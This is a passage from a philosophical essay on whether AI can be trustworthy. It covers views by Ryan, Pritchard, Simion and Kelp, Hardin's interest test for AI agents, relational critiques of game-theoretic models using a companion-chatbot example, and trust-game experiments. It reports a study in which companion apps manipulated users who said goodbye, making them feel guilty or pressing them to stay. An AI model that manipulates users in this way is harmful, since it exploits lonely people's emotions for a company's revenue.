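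Pettit's solution relies on people's desire for others' good opinion. If I trust you, I show that I think well of you, which gives you a reason to behave well to keep my good opinion. Faulkner agrees that this often happens, but you may want the money more than my good opinion, and if I know nothing about you, I can't rule that out.

Faulkner's own solution follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that no society could manage if its members valued trustworthiness only for its results. When people value it for its own sake, the trustor presumes that the other person will do the right thing, and a trustworthy trustee starts from the fact that the trustor depends on her, without first considering praise or future profit. In Faulkner's view, such people see the transfer of money itself as a reason to return a fair share. He denies that this amounts to adding a preference for honesty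 to the payoffs.

He also argues that this kind of trust can't be the three-place kind, in which one person trusts another to do something. The value of trusting a mechanic to give an honest quotation is mainly that you get one. If people value trust for its own sake, its basic form must be an attitude to a person, or to people in general. Noonan says the argument's most important assumption is that these two forms are purely attitudes. Faulkner says three-place trust, by contrast, combines an attitude with an act of reliance.

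Even if Faulkner is right about how trusting people think, their presumption can cost them money. If only half the traders in a region are honest, the wholesaler will lose 2.50 on average each time he presumes a trader is honest. Faulkner accepts that concrete evidence of this kind would normally destroy the attitude of trust and the wholesaler would then have to calculate. He does not claim that every rational person must value trust, and he admits that a society could lose the habit.

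A game theorist could further argue that someone who has grown up where most strangers are honest already has evidence about the next stranger, so he is not in the state of ignorance that creates the problem. Faulkner makes much the same objection to Gauthier, and acknowledges that a solution based on beliefs about one's society would be close in some ways to his own.

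## Can a machine be trustworthy or only reliable?

The frightened trader returns the money from the wrong motive, but a program that looks for tumours in X-rays may have no motives at all. Yet in 2019 an expert group of the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that apply the word to the technology itself, as well as to the people and organisations behind it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Some philosophers agree that a machine can only be reliable. Others think it can be trustworthy in a way that suits machines, and still others ask which concept of trust would be most useful.

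### Only reliable

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three accounts of trust. All three require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable to its actions. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet these conditions. The affective account also requires the trustee to act from goodwill and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. The normative account also requires the trustee to have a commitment to the trustor and be able to take the blame for breaking it. Ryan argues that AI fails both accounts because it feels nothing and cannot be responsible for its actions. On the rational account, the trustor predicts what the trustee will do, and the trustee's motive does not matter. AI meets this account's requirements, but Ryan thinks the account describes reliance, not trust.

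He discusses only narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. Today's agents can do far more than the systems he had in mind, but most of his argument still applies, because wider abilities would not by themselves give agents feelings or make them responsible for anything.

Ryan's reasons for equating the rational account with reliance are less convincing. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he says that competent people with the same evidence should agree about whether someone is reliable but may differ about whether to trust him. Hardin can explain this difference while still treating trust as a prediction, because the same man may need your business but not mine. Ryan also says that predictions of reliability look only at past behaviour, whereas people sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before. But Kreps's wholesaler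 predicted the trader's conduct from her payoffs without knowing her past, and an old enemy's payoffs may have changed.

The rational account in Ryan's comparison ignores motive, but Hardin's does not. Ryan says the rational account would let women trust a sexist employer who fears the law, but Hardin could deny that they can trust him. Zanotti and colleagues class Hardin with the theorists for whom the trustee's motivation matters. Ryan cites Hardin for the three-part form of trust but does not consider his idea of encapsulated interest, which requires a particular motive but not goodwill or a sense of duty. Showing that AI lacks goodwill and responsibility therefore does not settle whether it passes Hardin's test.

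Ryan also worries that calling a self-driving car trustworthy may make it easier for the manufacturer to blame the car for a crash. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask whether the organisations that build and use AI are trustworthy.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI does not qualify for even the kind of trust that people place in a parachute. He is concerned with AI as a source of information. A trustworthy informant, he argues, must at least present what she believes. He borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they might feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of what she taught. In Pritchard's view, generative AI does not understand its own output and so has no beliefs to present, which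 makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether it understands.

But people trust thermometers, so Pritchard needs a second argument. He distinguishes reliability, a high probability of the right result, from safety, which means that the result could not easily have been wrong. A parachute with a flaw that nearly jams it on every jump may open 99 per cent of the time, but it is not safe. Generative AI is usually right because its training makes it imitate expert answers. But Pritchard argues that it is indifferent to the truth, so it can easily produce a false statement or an invented source. Someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot produced it therefore doesn't know that it is true, though she can come to know it by checking.

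A risk-assessment theorist would also refuse that parachute, because a one per cent chance of death is too high. To see whether safety adds anything, compare two brands that each fail on one in 100 first jumps. Every parachute of the first brand comes close to jamming on every jump, and one time in 100 it does jam. In the second brand, 99 parachutes in 100 are sound and one never opens. The two brands are equally risky on the first jump. After one successful test, though, the owner of the second brand knows that her parachute is sound, while the owner of the first still faces a one per cent risk. How a machine produces its results is therefore evidence about its future results, just as a person's motives are evidence about their future conduct. If a chatbot's errors turn up unpredictably among questions that it usually answers well, it resembles the first brand, and a good record does not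 rule out an error next time.

Pritchard leaves open whether future AI might be trustworthy but doubts that agents will be, since developers build them by extending generative AI. His own skydiving example suggests how they might be. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute, so a fatal failure could not easily happen even if the main parachute is imperfect. An agent that runs the program it has written, or looks up the source it is about to cite, has a similar backup, provided that the check does not fail for the same reason as the original answer.

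### Trustworthy in its own way

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) say that the usual theories of trustworthiness are modelled too closely on human beings. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a factory robot is trustworthy, and that learning that it had no goodwill would not change the answer. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions.

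A heart ought to pump blood because hearts did so in our ancestors, which helps to explain why hearts still exist. Philosophers call this an etiological function, one that comes from a history of success. An artefact also has a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions. A knife has both, since its maker meant it to cut and people still make knives because earlier ones cut well. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. Their example is a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It works as its designer planned, but such programs exist because they find tumours, so this one fails to meet its obligations and is less trustworthy than a normal one.

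The example also counts against extending Hawley's commitment theory to machines by treating a machine's design as its commitment, because the defective program does everything its design requires. A self-driving car that accepted no instructions would also break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

On this account, a machine's function determines which other qualities it needs. A credit-scoring program should be able to explain its decisions, because people denied a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic program may not need to explain its decisions to patients if the explanation would be too technical for them to understand.

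Under this theory, a trustworthy machine must reliably do what it should. A car that breaks down every Monday is reliable in its way, but it does not do what cars should do. The standard does not depend on why the machine meets it. Applied to people, the theory would therefore count the frightened trader as trustworthy if she was firmly disposed to return the money she owed.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that machines can have obligations of this kind but asks which functions create the relevant ones. A diagnostic program has the function of representing something accurately. YouTube's recommender has the function of keeping people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and researchers have found that it recommends conspiracy theories disproportionately often. If every function creates relevant obligations, the recommender is fully trustworthy as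 long as it keeps people watching. If only representational functions do, the recommender is not trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for writing useful programs. Carter doubts that the two systems should be classed together.

Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* by accepting that every function counts. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, though what he does is appalling. In their view, moral norms bear on whether and how we should use the recommender, but not on how trustworthy it is.

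Hardin's three-part relation includes the person who trusts, whereas Kelp and Simion specify a machine's task but not the person for whom the machine performs it. That person matters because the gangster is trustworthy to his boss, but his victims have no reason to trust him. Similarly, YouTube can trust the recommender to hold an audience, but a viewer who wants accurate information needs to know whether it serves her. The past successes that gave a machine its function may have benefited someone other than the person deciding whether to trust it.

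Kelp and Simion also reply to the philosopher Fei Song, who defends the goodwill view. As they present her argument, present-day AI can only be reliable, but it works within networks that include people with goodwill. On her view, we can and should trust such a network if its people are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. A patient could then trust a hospital's cancer service, including its doctors and engineers, while merely relying on its software. Ryan had already rejected an earlier proposal to trust the AI as one member of a network. He argued that trust in the whole need not extend to each part, just as a passenger can resent an airline's bad service without resenting any member of its staff. Song's proposal avoids this objection because it places trust in the network rather than in the AI.

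Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. A clinic might send all its appointment letters on time and still fail patients who cannot read the language the letters are written in. If so, trustworthy people and reliable machines do not guarantee a trustworthy network, and someone has to examine how the network affects the people who depend on it.

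Song also objects that if AI could be trustworthy, it could betray us, which seems implausible. Kelp and Simion reply that if betrayal requires only a normative expectation, a machine can betray us, because its function supplies the norm. But a heart has a function too, and hardly anyone would say that a failing heart had betrayed its owner. A norm that comes only from a function doesn't seem to be the kind that makes betrayal possible.

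Kelp and Simion's most practical argument is that some programs diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients who distrust these programs may refuse to rely on them and suffer as a result. Kelp and Simion conclude that we need an account on which such programs can deserve trust. This is a reason to want a concept of trust that applies to programs, but it is not evidence that our existing concept does.

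### Which concept of trust is worth having?

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) argues that people can partly choose what "trust" should cover, much as astronomers chose a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto. He says we need the concept to distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, account for how we feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He compares theories that restrict trust to agents with theories that do not, such as C. Thi Nguyen's view that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do what we expect.

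On Nguyen's view, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear. A violinist can trust her bow, and if it breaks during a concert she may feel more than disappointment. Viehoff finds that both kinds of theory can meet all four requirements, each in its own way, so neither is clearly better as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

People may apply the wider concept to a chatbot while still expecting the goodwill that belongs to the narrower one. Ryan fears this kind of confusion. Viehoff thinks critics overlook a drawback of reserving trust for people, which is that we then couldn't distrust machines either. Many users have little choice about relying on technology from large companies whose aims may differ from theirs. Saying that they distrust it expresses more than saying that they don't rely on it, and may press designers to meet higher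 standards. Viehoff concedes that whether this benefit outweighs the risk of confusion depends on how people would use the words. Critics could also reply that users can still distrust the company. That is enough when the company is the problem, but less helpful when a well-meaning company has built something that behaves unpredictably.

Zanotti and colleagues would keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" for a separate concept with the same core as trust between people. In both cases, trustworthiness requires reliability and some further guarantee to someone in a vulnerable position. That guarantee may come from goodwill or moral obligation between people, while for AI they look to fairness, transparency, respect for users' autonomy and human oversight.

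They support this with programs that match doctors at detecting skin cancer in tests but perform much worse on dark skin. For a patient with dark skin, though, such a program is unreliable, so the example does not quite show that reliability is not enough. Their point about opacity is stronger, because a program could be equally accurate for everyone and still leave a misdiagnosed patient unable to find out what went wrong or who was responsible. But transparency differs from the guarantee a person can give. A colleague who holds your ladder has a moral obligation not to let you fall, which gives her a reason to hold on. Transparency gives a program no such reason. It helps people catch the program's mistakes, so it does little good if nobody checks.

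Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting with reliance and asks what people want from it. They want it to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated to what the system can do. A doctor relies appropriately on a program that reads X-rays if he follows the program when it is right and his own judgement when the program is wrong. Suppose the program reads 90 out of 100 scans correctly. A doctor who always follows it relies on it appropriately 90 times and too much 10 times. A doctor who catches half of its errors and never overrules it when it is right relies on it appropriately 95 times.

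Ferrario imagines a lung specialist called Bob who makes good use of an AI program but spends hours reading its documentation and asking colleagues for second opinions. Other doctors use it equally well with much less effort, so their reliance is more efficient. Drawing on Loi and colleagues' formula, Ferrario treats trust as a measure of that efficiency. On this account, trust comes in degrees and is present wherever there is reliance, so the question of whether AI can be trusted at all no longer arises.

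The proposal gives experimenters something to measure, though usually only afterwards, because a doctor who already knew the right diagnosis would not need the program. The proposal mostly leaves out whose purposes a system serves. This may not matter much when a hospital, a software firm and a patient all want an accurate reading, but it matters more when an agent is spending a user's money.

### Hardin's test applied to an AI agent

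Hardin's theory does address that problem, because its test is whether the trustee values the relationship and therefore takes the trustor's interests into account in the relevant matter. He wrote about people and institutions, so applying the test to an AI agent means extrapolating from his theory. For example, if a travel company uses an AI developer's model to deploy an agent that books trips for a traveller, the trustee could be the agent, the company or the developer.

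The agent itself is the least likely to pass Hardin's test of encapsulated interest. If it keeps no record of its users, it cannot expect to deal with any of them again. If it has a memory, it can use what it knows about a user without wanting to maintain the relationship. Developers can train an agent to look after its users, and it may do so consistently. Hardin would probably compare this to trustworthiness that comes from character, if an agent can have one, rather than to encapsulated interest. Such a disposition could have an advantage, because it would not depend on future dealings and so need not weaken as they came to an end.

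The company does have future dealings to lose. Suppose the traveller's future business is worth $200 to it, and a hotel offers a $30 commission for a room that suits her less well than another at the same price. If she would leave on finding out, the company's expected loss from steering her to that room is $200 multiplied by the chance that she finds out. Honesty pays only if that chance is above 15 per cent. But she uses the agent to avoid comparing hotels, and the more she leaves to it, the less likely she is to notice, which weakens the company's reason to be honest. Other people's checks can restore that reason, because the same software serves every customer and a journalist who tests it on a few bookings could expose what it does to all of them.

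The developer's relationship with the traveller may be less direct. If its customer is the travel company, it wants to preserve that relationship and has reason to consider the traveller mainly when the company or the public would object to how she is treated. If she subscribes to the developer's own agent, the developer is in much the same position as the travel company.

A strong interest in keeping a user is still not enough. Carter describes YouTube's recommender as existing to keep people watching, so its owner has a strong reason to want viewers to come back. But the owner can keep them watching without caring whether they believe false things or lose sleep, much as McLeod's daydreaming employer took only some of the women's interests into account. The traveller should therefore consider each of her interests separately. The company has good reason to protect her card details, because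 a theft would hurt them both, but the commission gives it a reason to choose the wrong hotel.

When interests diverge in this way, Hardin's theory suggests changing the incentives or relying on something other than trust. The company could charge her a fee and refuse commissions, or the law could require it to disclose any commissions it takes. She could also check the expensive bookings herself. These safeguards matter most when she has little power over the company as a customer, for example because moving years of records to a competitor would be too much trouble, or when the company is about to close and has no future business to protect.

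Even a company with every reason to look after a traveller has to do so through its booking agent. A human agent who wants to keep his job has his own reason to follow the company's wishes. A software agent may have no such reason, and it follows those wishes only as well as its training and instructions allow. It may misread a request, or have learned something in training that nobody intended. If the traveller knows that the company wants to keep her as a customer, she can infer what it probably wants from its agent, but she still needs evidence that the agent will book the right flight.

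## The objection that transactional models miss the ethics of relations with machines

Applying Hardin's test means treating the traveller, the travel company and the developer as separate parties and working out what each stands to gain from the others. Some philosophers object to starting from separate parties, because they think people live in relationships that already carry obligations. They argue that a model containing only the parties' options, information and payoffs leaves those obligations out.

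### Individuals first or relations first

The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh contrasts two approaches to trust. In the approach he calls contractarian-individualist, separate individuals come first and create a social relation by deciding to trust one another. His examples include Gambetta's definition of trust as a subjective probability. In the phenomenological-social approach, which Coeckelbergh prefers, the relation comes first and trust is already part of it. For example, a small child trusts her parents without first assessing them and deciding to do so.

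The two approaches also explain obligations differently. Suppose a stranger in a waiting room asks you to watch her bag, and you agree. On the individualist approach, her request and your agreement create an obligation, so you owe her an explanation if you wander off. On the social approach, her request draws on responsibilities people already have to one another, many of them unspoken.

An individualist might reply that people trust by default and stop only when they have a reason to. Coeckelbergh answers that people can change a default, whereas they often can't help trusting or mistrusting, even when they have good reasons not to. He is probably right about the experience of trusting, but Hardin, who also denied that people can choose whom to trust, still thought that trust was a belief about how someone would act.

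Coeckelbergh offers several criteria for trust in robots. The simplest is performance, such as whether a cleaning robot cleans. Another is how the robot functions as an artificial agent, including how independently it operates and how it interacts with others. If it talks and seems to act freely, people may respond to it as a social partner and give it what he calls virtual trust. Even a robot that looks nothing like a person can become so much a part of a household that its owners trust it without thinking about it. Finally, he asks how living with robots changes the way people understand themselves. All these criteria depend partly on culture, and he suggests that robots in elderly care may seem less troubling in some parts of the world than in others.

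Apart from performance, the criteria mostly explain how people come to trust robots rather than when they should. Coeckelbergh thinks a robot appears trustworthy if it plays its part in social life well, but a skilled impostor appears trustworthy for the same reason. He accepts that he has not settled when trust in a robot is justified and warns that people may trust some robots too much.

### Trust as a moral relationship

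*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) discusses what a trustworthy party owes and objects to frameworks like the European Commission's, which treat trust as something developers can build into a system and auditors can certify. A company can complete every checklist and still leave the people its system affects with no more power than before.

They take from relational ethics the idea that to trust is to accept vulnerability within a moral relationship, rather than to calculate a risk, and that this brings obligations of honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. They also draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On their reading, trust creates obligations on both sides. They add that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust an AI system even if it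 meets every formal standard.

Amugongo and colleagues ask designers to work with the affected community over the long term, guided by four principles. Communitarianism means designing for the good of the whole community, especially its marginalised members. Respect for others includes asking both communities and individuals for consent to use their data. Integrity means doing what is right even when no law requires it. Design publicity means explaining from the start what a system is for and why its designers built it as they did.

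One of their examples is a program that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would help set its goals before anyone built it, and agree on what counted as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. Once the program was in use, doctors could see its failure rates, and the developers could go back to an earlier version if an update made its advice worse. If it harmed a patient, the team would have to admit the failure, investigate it and try to repair the damage.

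A game theorist would recommend some of this too, since published failure rates make checking easier, but the patients' say in what counts as success and the duty to make amends come from the ethics. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of whether their methods produce trust. They mostly describe trust between people who deal with each other through AI, but at one point they hope that doctors and patients will trust the AI itself as a "benevolent partner in care".

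### The argument and a test case

Put together from these two sources, the relational objection to game-theoretic models of trust runs as follows.

1. Trust belongs to social relations, and people usually find themselves in those relations before they make any choice about them.
2. These relations carry obligations, so someone who betrays another person's trust wrongs that person as well as causing a loss.
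3. People now have such relations with machines, or with other people through machines.
4. A game-theoretic model contains only separate parties with their options, information and payoffs.
5. Such a model therefore leaves out part of what makes a machine, or the people responsible for it, worthy of trust.

Critics who say that transactional models miss the ethics of relations with machines may mean that payoffs omit obligations, that the models treat any two trustees who behave alike as interchangeable, or that a game between a user and a machine leaves out the people behind the machine. These claims need different evidence, and one could be true without the others.

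Suppose that Ines, a widow of eighty, pays $20 a month for a companion chatbot. It talks to her every evening, asks after her grandchildren and reminds her to take her tablets. The company spends $8 of that on running it for her and keeps the other $12. It designed the chatbot to look after her well because contented customers renew. Such products are now common. According to *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance*, they range from text-based chatbots to humanlike characters, and researchers think they may bring short-term emotional relief but worry that users will come to depend on them.

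### What the payoffs leave out

Payoffs do omit obligations. Without the words "honours" and "exploits", the payoffs in Kreps's game could describe a card game in which taking 15 instead of 10 is a clever and fair move. The modeller chooses those words because he already knows that the trader owes the wholesaler money.

The omission would matter to Ines if the cost of running her chatbot rose to $21 a month. The company would then lose $1 a month on her and might switch the chatbot off overnight. If the service was worth $30 a month to her, she would lose $10 a month, or nothing if a rival sold an equally good chatbot for $20. But for three years the company has encouraged her to confide in its chatbot, and she may think it owed her a warning.

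Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, compare companies that provide AI companions with parents who can no longer afford a nanny. Caring parents would prepare their child for the parting, and a nanny who had grown fond of the child might help. The provider of an AI companion cares about the user only as far as doing so benefits the company. The paper also describes an update that stopped the companion app Replika from reciprocating users' sexual advances. Some users reported that the change had harmed them.

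A game theorist can reply that a model of incentives doesn't have to be a theory of ethics. Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, warns against inferring that simulated empathy must be ethical if it has good effects. She remarks that studies might show that lying is beneficial, but this would not make it good. Similarly, a game theorist can show that the company gains by closing overnight without approving of the closure. Someone who thinks the company owes its users three months' notice also needs to know that giving it would cost $3 per user. If a regulator held a deposit of more than $3 per user and returned it only to companies that gave notice, the company would do better to give notice.

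This is a good defence of using game theory to predict what the company will do, but a weaker defence of using it alone to judge whether the company is trustworthy, because someone first has to decide what honouring Ines's trust would involve. A modeller can lower the company's payoff for breaking a norm, but the size of that reduction represents how strongly the company responds to an obligation, not whether it has one.

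Coeckelbergh's idea that relations come before choices is a weaker objection to the models. A game theorist can accept that the social relation came first, and that the wholesaler and the trader learned from society the expectations that lead them to one equilibrium or another, even though game theory doesn't explain where those expectations came from.

### When the same behaviour comes from different trustees

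Ines used to spend her evenings with a neighbour who came because he was fond of her, then with a paid carer, and now with a chatbot she bought. Suppose all three gave her equally good company. A critic might say that a game-theoretic model can't represent the difference between them.

Earp and colleagues, who include Coeckelbergh, distinguish care from transaction. People in a caring relationship help each other according to need and don't expect a direct return, while people in a transaction each expect a fair one. A chatbot can behave as if it cares, but a company is selling that service, so the apparent care may end if the payments stop.

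But a model can represent this difference. The neighbour enjoys Ines's company or wants her to be well, so his payoffs give him a reason to come whether or not she pays, whereas the company's payoffs give it a reason to provide the chatbot only while she pays. The model treats the two as interchangeable only if they would behave alike in every situation, which raises the same dispute as the two traders who were both certain to return the money.

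Help that depends on payment is not wrong either. Earp and colleagues point out that a nurse would normally stop feeding and washing a patient if nobody paid her. Patients understand this, and some nurses come to care about them anyway. Ines knew that her carer was paid, whereas a chatbot that behaves like a friend may make her forget that she is a customer.

Earp and colleagues think this leaves designers with a dilemma. If the chatbot keeps reminding Ines that it is a commercial product, she may be hurt that her friend doesn't care about her. If it seldom reminds her, she may believe it does care and tell it things she would never tell a company. Suppose the chatbot is worth $30 a month to her while she believes it cares, but only $15 if she knows it doesn't. At $20 a month, she would cancel if she understood this, so the company profits from her mistake. A payoff model can therefore show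 why the company is tempted to leave her mistaken, but explaining why it shouldn't requires a norm of honesty.

An example in which the behaviour really is identical supports the relational view better. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it is a serious failure for an app that screens people for mental health problems. A game theorist could write a different game for each case, but would first have to know the kind of relationship to decide which reply honoured the user's trust.

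Sedlakova makes such expectations central. She would ask whether a system supports the norms of the practice it enters, such as honesty and responsibility in psychotherapy, not how closely it resembles a human. A therapist can justify what she did and apologise for it, but Sedlakova doubts that an apology from an AI system would mean anything. She suggests that designers of AI companions might learn more from relations between people and animals than from imitating therapists.

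Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues that sophisticated autonomous systems lie somewhere between persons and objects, and that trust comes in degrees. In her view, philosophers who say we can only rely on machines, not trust them, treat a self-driving car like a shelf, even though a shelf may collapse and break a vase while a car may have to "choose" which of two pedestrians to hit. She adds that defining a machine's trustworthiness by its function, as Simion and Kelp do, also leaves out the moral side of the relationship.

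High stakes alone do not place the car between a person and a shelf, since a bridge can also kill people and Coleman's rule already allows for large losses. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines and answers that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses the situation before it acts. But an implanted defibrillator also assesses a patient's heartbeat before shocking it, and few people would consider the device halfway to being a person. Her example is more convincing as a reminder that the car also puts pedestrians at risk. They never chose to rely on it, so a trust game between the passenger and the car would leave them out.

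### The people behind the machine

Researchers who use trust games to study AI often model only two parties. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) recommends the trust game as a "bilateral framework" in which the trustee's responses directly reveal its trustworthiness. In this game, Ines would be the trustor and her chatbot the trustee. But the company decides how the chatbot responds, can change it at any time and receives her money. Earp and colleagues call this a layered relationship and compare it to a patient's relationship with a doctor and, in the background, an insurance company whose interests may differ from the patient's and the doctor's.

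The company's interests may differ from Ines's when she wants to say good night. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a GPT model to play a human user who chatted with six companion apps and then said goodbye. The study collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. In one, the chatbot implied that the user would hurt it by leaving. In another, it pressed the user to answer questions.

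Suppose Ines has a 90 per cent chance of renewing each month if the chatbot lets her go politely, and a 95 per cent chance if it makes her feel guilty. At $12 a month, the company can expect to earn $120 from her in the first case and $240 in the second. A game between Ines and the chatbot leaves out the company, which earns the extra $120, so it can't explain why the chatbot behaves as it does.

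Game theorists can easily add the company to the model. They can also add a daughter who sometimes reads Ines's conversations and would cancel the subscription as soon as she saw the chatbot pressing her mother to stay. If her chance of noticing in any month is above one in 19, the company does better to let Ines go politely. The earlier models with users, developers, regulators and journalists extend the game similarly. The claim about hidden people is therefore a sound objection to many two-player models, but not to game theory in general.

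Adding players to the model doesn't solve the whole problem, because some of the people affected have no choice to make. Suppose Ines spends so many evenings with the chatbot that she stops visiting an old friend. A modeller can include the friend's loss, but it won't change what the company does unless the company cares about the friend or somebody makes it pay. The same is true of Donati's pedestrians. When Amugongo and colleagues ask designers to let affected communities help set a system's goals, they are in effect asking them to give a move to people who would otherwise have none.

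There may also be nobody with a continuing interest in the machine. Earp and colleagues observe that people can increasingly run open models on their own computers, without a provider in control. If Ines's grandson set one up for her, no company could switch it off or profit from keeping her awake, but none would be responsible for looking after her either. If the chatbot gave her bad advice about her tablets, it might be hard to say who should apologise.

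### Misplaced attachment

Talk of relationships with machines may encourage lonely people to become attached to something that can't care about them. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, recommends treating "trust in AI" as a metaphor and placing real trust in the developers, implementers and health professionals who deploy and use the technology. Like Ryan, it favours speaking of a tool's reliability. It also calls for developers to warn users against treating a tool as a person where doing so could cause psychological harm.

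*Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* (Safdari, 2024) defends trust in machines themselves. Safdari rejects the arguments that the concept of trust applies only to human beings, that people feel disappointed by machines but not betrayed, and that trusting machines would be harmful. On Safdari's account, trust in a machine begins with empathy rather than a judgement that it is reliable. People who empathise with a machine start to treat it as something like another mind, which Safdari calls an "otheroid", and can come to trust it in a basic way through a rich history of interaction.

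This could well be how Ines came to trust her chatbot. But a chatbot that makes her feel guilty for saying good night exploits the same empathy. The company can also build a friendly history with her for profit, much as an uncommitted trader builds a clean record. Even if Safdari is right that she trusts the chatbot, her trust may not be well grounded.

The danger of misplaced attachment counts more against some relational views than others. Amugongo and colleagues hold that designers violate norms of honesty and respect if they encourage emotional attachment that leads to deception or manipulation, so the guilt-inducing chatbot is wrong on this view. The objection is stronger against Coeckelbergh, who regards producing the right appearance as part of ordinary social life and thinks it can support trust instead of undermining it.

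Ines would be just as dependent on a machine if we reserved the word "trust" for people. Suppose she becomes frail and the company rents her a robot that helps her out of bed. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, which discusses such care robots, quotes the sociologist Barbara Misztal's remark that trust offers a solution to our vulnerability but also exposes us to more risks. If the robot stops working one morning, Ines will be stuck in bed whether she trusted it or only relied on it. A warning that the robot is only a tool may keep her from expecting affection from it, but the company still has to make sure somebody comes to help her up.

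## Do people trust as the models predict?

The wholesaler in Kreps's game keeps his stock because he works out that the trader would steal it. Experimenters have put thousands of people in much the same position, with real money, and many of them hand it over. They may do so because they expect strangers to be fair, so this alone doesn't show that trust is more than a forecast of payoffs. Researchers have therefore run later experiments to find out what else leads people to hand over money.

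### Money sent to strangers

Backward induction predicts that trustors in the investment game will send nothing. When Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe had 32 pairs of Minnesota undergraduates play it, 30 trustors sent something. According to EconPort, the average was $5.16 out of $10, and five trustors sent everything. Among the 28 trustees whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or less and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent. On average, trustors lost 50 cents.

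So some people are not selfish, or do not expect others to be. But the trustors could still have been acting on a forecast of what they would get back. They needed a third of the tripled money to break even, and trustees returned about 30 per cent, so a slightly optimistic forecast would be enough to explain why trustors sent money.

Berg and her co-authors then gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the earlier players had done. It showed that trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. A trustor who saw the game as an investment could have learned from this that $5 was a good amount to send. Yet the average amount sent rose by only 20 cents, to $5.36. Trustees changed more, returning $6.46 on average, so trustors now gained $1.10, though the increase in returns was only weakly significant.

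In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trustors sent less when the experimenters paid only at random, when the other player was simulated, and when the game took place in Africa. Trustees returned less when they were students, when they played both roles, and when the multiplier was lower. Johnson and Mislin found no significant effect of the double-blind procedure, so a wish to impress the experimenters probably doesn't explain much of what trustors sent.

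In many such studies, trustors lose money on average. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) point out that if people saw trust only as an investment, they would be making bad investments repeatedly. A defender of the forecasting view could reply that most of these people played once, so they had no chance to learn from their losses. To answer that, an experimenter has to change the trustor's reasons for sending money and see what happens.

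### Separating trust from generosity

A trustor who sends $5 may simply want to give a stranger some money. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated this motive from trust by comparing the ordinary investment game with one in which the trustee could not return anything, so any money sent was a gift. If, for example, trustors sent $6 on average in the ordinary game and $4 when nothing could come back, only $2 of the $6 would depend on the hope of a return.

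Cox's remaining game applied the same idea to trustees. They received money that no trustor had chosen to send, and could give some back. As EconPort explains, these trustees have no kindness to repay, so any who return money must be generous or dislike being better off than the other player. Any extra money that trustees return in the ordinary game is a response to what the trustor did.

Cox found that trustors sent less when trustees could not return anything, and that trustees returned less when nobody had chosen to trust them. Only the result about trustors has replicated well. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, reproduced it with people recruited from an online job market, but did not reproduce the result about trustees. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*,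 found the same pattern in an online sample in the United States.

This matters for Karen Jones's theory, in which a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. If a trustee returns just as much when the money arrives automatically, she may only be sharing a windfall. D'Cruz's complaint that the trustee's motive in this game is indeterminate therefore has some experimental support. But failing to find a difference online does not prove that there is none, and other experiments suggest that trustees care how a betrayal would affect the trustor.

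### A person or a lottery

If trust is only a forecast, a 60 per cent chance that a stranger will be honest should be as attractive as a 60 per cent chance of winning a lottery with the same payoffs. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in the United States in 2004. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) extended the test to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, for a total of 833 participants.

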